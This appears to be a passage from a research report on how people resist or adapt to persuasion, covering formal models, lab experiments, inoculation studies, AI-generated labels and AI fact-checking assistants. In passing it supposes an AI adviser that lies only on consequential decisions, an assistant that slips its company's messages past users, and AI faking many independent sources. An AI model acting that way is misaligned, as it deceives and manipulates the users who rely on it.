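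### Audiences that are easier or harder to move

In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) applies the same example to judges who give their prior beliefs the wrong weight. The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7, and the judge raises these odds to a power α before combining them with the evidence. The power is 1 for a rational judge, lower for one who neglects the starting odds, and higher for one who clings to them.

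| Judge | Most defendants the prosecutor can convict with one investigation |
|---|---|
| Rational (α = 1) | 60% |
| Neglects the starting odds (α = 0.5) | 76% |
| Clings to the starting odds (α = 2) | 43% |

The prosecutor can also exploit the neglectful judge by first holding a hearing that reveals nothing. She updates anyway, which raises her belief in guilt from 30% to about 40%, and the prosecutor can then convict 87% of defendants. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a cautious audience that changes its belief too little after any one message but drifts to a more extreme belief when the persuader repeats it.

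In the laboratory, people often resist persuasion more than theory predicts. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran a game in which a hidden ball had a one in three chance of being red and the persuader wanted people to guess red. In theory, the persuader can get that guess two thirds of the time by leaving people exactly 50% sure that the ball is red. In two similar experiments they cite, people who were left this unsure guessed red only about half the time, which cuts the persuader's success rate to about a third, no better than telling the truth. Fréchette and colleagues also found that listeners were too sceptical in some versions of their game, although in earlier experiments, where persuaders could say anything, listeners were often too trusting.

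People's most serious weakness in resisting persuasion may be that they treat messages from a common source as independent. Suppose ten websites support a claim, and each is right 60% of the time. If they are independent, a reader who started out undecided should be 98% sure. If one person wrote all ten, the reader should be only 60% sure. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a persuader who wants a reader who makes this mistake to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. The persuader can succeed a third of the time with one message, two thirds of the time with ten carefully coordinated messages, and almost always with enough messages. They call this a worst case, since their reader never suspects coordination. But it shows that the limit on persuading rational people does little to protect someone who can't tell where messages come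 from, and AI makes it easy to produce many apparently separate sources.

### When manipulators multiply

People who know that manipulators are common can protect themselves by believing everyone less. Suppose half of all products are good. An honest reviewer is right 90% of the time, and a manipulator calls every product good. If m is the share of reviewers who are manipulators, and shoppers can't tell them apart, a "good" review justifies a belief of

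(0.9 + 0.1m) / (1 + m)

If no reviewers are manipulators, a positive review makes a shopper 90% confident that a product is good. That confidence falls to 63% when half of reviewers are manipulators and to 52% when nine in ten are, barely above the 50% the shopper would have without a review. A manipulator can therefore raise a shopper's confidence by 40 percentage points when the other reviewers are honest, but by only 2 when nine in ten reviewers are manipulators. More intelligent manipulators would not do better in this example, because shoppers already can't distinguish them from honest reviewers.

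Honest reviewers lose influence too, and can lose it suddenly. A shopper who wants to be 75% sure before buying will act on a good review as long as fewer than about 23% of reviewers are manipulators. Above that share, the shopper ignores all good reviews. Bad reviews remain just as informative, because only honest reviewers write them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader chose its contents.

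This protection depends on shoppers knowing how common manipulators are. A shopper who thinks there are none will still be 90% confident after a good review, even when only 52% confidence is justified. Manipulators can therefore profit until shoppers learn how common they are.

### Learning to recognise persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn what marketers want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. A compliment no longer works as one once a customer recognises it as a sales technique. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that in most studies this knowledge makes people resist more and think less of the marketer, though results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers and found that telling people that content is sponsored lowered the content's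 credibility and people's opinion of the brand, and increased their resistance.

People now respond much less to some methods of persuasion than they once did. About 44% of the people who saw one of the first web banner advertisements, in 1994, reportedly clicked on it. Typical rates are now around 0.1%. Some of the fall came about because banners lost their novelty and advertising grew so much, but people also learned to look past banners. In a 1998 study of "banner blindness", Jan Benway and David Lane found that people searching a website often missed a link in a banner even when it was what they were looking for.

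People have also become less willing to answer telephone calls. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they don't generally answer calls from unknown numbers. This protects them however persuasive the callers are, because they hear fewer of their appeals.

Researchers have tried to speed up such learning through inoculation, which warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them a weak example. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. Recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than resisting it in a real argument. The benefit also fades, though reminders can make it last longer. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found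 that the effect of an inoculation game lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but faded substantially within two months when they didn't.

Labelling messages as AI-generated has so far provided little protection. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it, but it didn't significantly change how far their opinions moved. One explanation is that "written by AI" doesn't reveal who is behind a message or what they want, whereas "sponsored" reveals a motive. That explanation is incomplete, however, because labelling books as sponsored barely weakened the sales chatbot described earlier. People might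 also come to distrust the AI label after enough bad experiences. Even a well-founded warning can lose its effect, because people sometimes remember a message after they have stopped connecting it with its unreliable source. A meta-analysis of this "sleeper effect" by Kumkale and Albarracín found it mainly when both the arguments and the warning had a strong effect at first.

### How long adaptation takes

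People learn quickly when they find out someone has deceived them. Suppose a shopper thinks a product reviewer is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator. The reviewer then praises a product that turns out to be bad. A manipulator is ten times as likely as an honest reviewer to do this, so the shopper should be 91% sure that the reviewer is a manipulator. However, the manipulator can start again under another name.

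Someone who never discovers a deception learns nothing from it. A buyer usually finds out whether a vacuum cleaner works, but a voter may never find out whether a claim about immigration was false. People should therefore adapt much faster to deception in shopping than in politics. They should also adapt slowly to an AI adviser that is right nearly all the time and lies only about decisions that matter.

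A population with no experience of a method can suffer badly before it adapts. Albania was one of the world's most isolated countries under communism, and few people there knew how financial markets worked. In *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000), the economist Christopher Jarvis reports that about two thirds of the population put money into fraudulent investment schemes, whose debts at their peak equalled almost half of the country's annual output. The schemes grew for years, then failed within months. Their collapse in 1997 cost many families their savings, and the unrest that followed brought down the government and killed about 2,000 people. The case suggests that people can be gullible even when much is at stake.

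AI may be able to invent new methods of persuasion faster than people can learn about them from experience. Institutions can sometimes keep up better, because a spam filter or a bank's new rule on transfers protects millions of people at once, including those who have never heard of the fraud it is meant to stop.

### AI assistants as defenders

An AI assistant could check claims during a conversation, which people rarely have time to do, and notice that ten articles came from one press release. Suppose half of a product's reviewers are manipulators, and an assistant blocks 90% of them but no honest reviewers. Manipulators then make up 9% of the reviewers a shopper sees, and a good review justifies 83% confidence that the product is good, compared with 63% without the assistant.

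There is some evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with about 2,000 Americans who believed in them. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas an assistant would also have to help people who had not asked for a correction.

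An unreliable AI assistant can mislead the people who use it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines it had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones when it said it was unsure. Current models make fewer mistakes, which could lead people to rely on them more and check them less.

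The user must also trust whoever controls the assistant. A company whose assistant filtered everything its users read could let its own messages through, and few users would notice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the related concern that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Using assistants from competing companies would help, as long as the companies didn't share interests or errors.

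### The cost of distrust

When people stop listening to manipulators, they often stop listening to honest speakers too. Pew's telephone pollsters weren't selling anything, but their response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Inoculation can have a similar side effect. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more inclined to call any news false, without getting better at telling true from false.

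Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how common falsehoods are. Suppose someone sees 95 true messages and 5 false ones, and believes 80% of the true and 40% of the false. If a warning lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, they will believe, on average, 0.5 fewer false messages and 9.5 fewer true ones. If half of the 100 messages were false, they would believe five fewer of each.

Mercier thinks a flood of AI-written junk would do limited damage, because most people judge news largely by its source and could continue to rely on newspapers or colleagues they trust. He accepts that this safeguard would fail if those sources became unreliable, and that governments people don't trust may try to discredit everyone else. During the Second World War, he says, German propagandists could no longer get Germans to believe them, so they tried to discredit the BBC. He expects this tactic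 to work only where there is little trust to begin with, since it isn't obvious how to make people abandon a source that has served them well.
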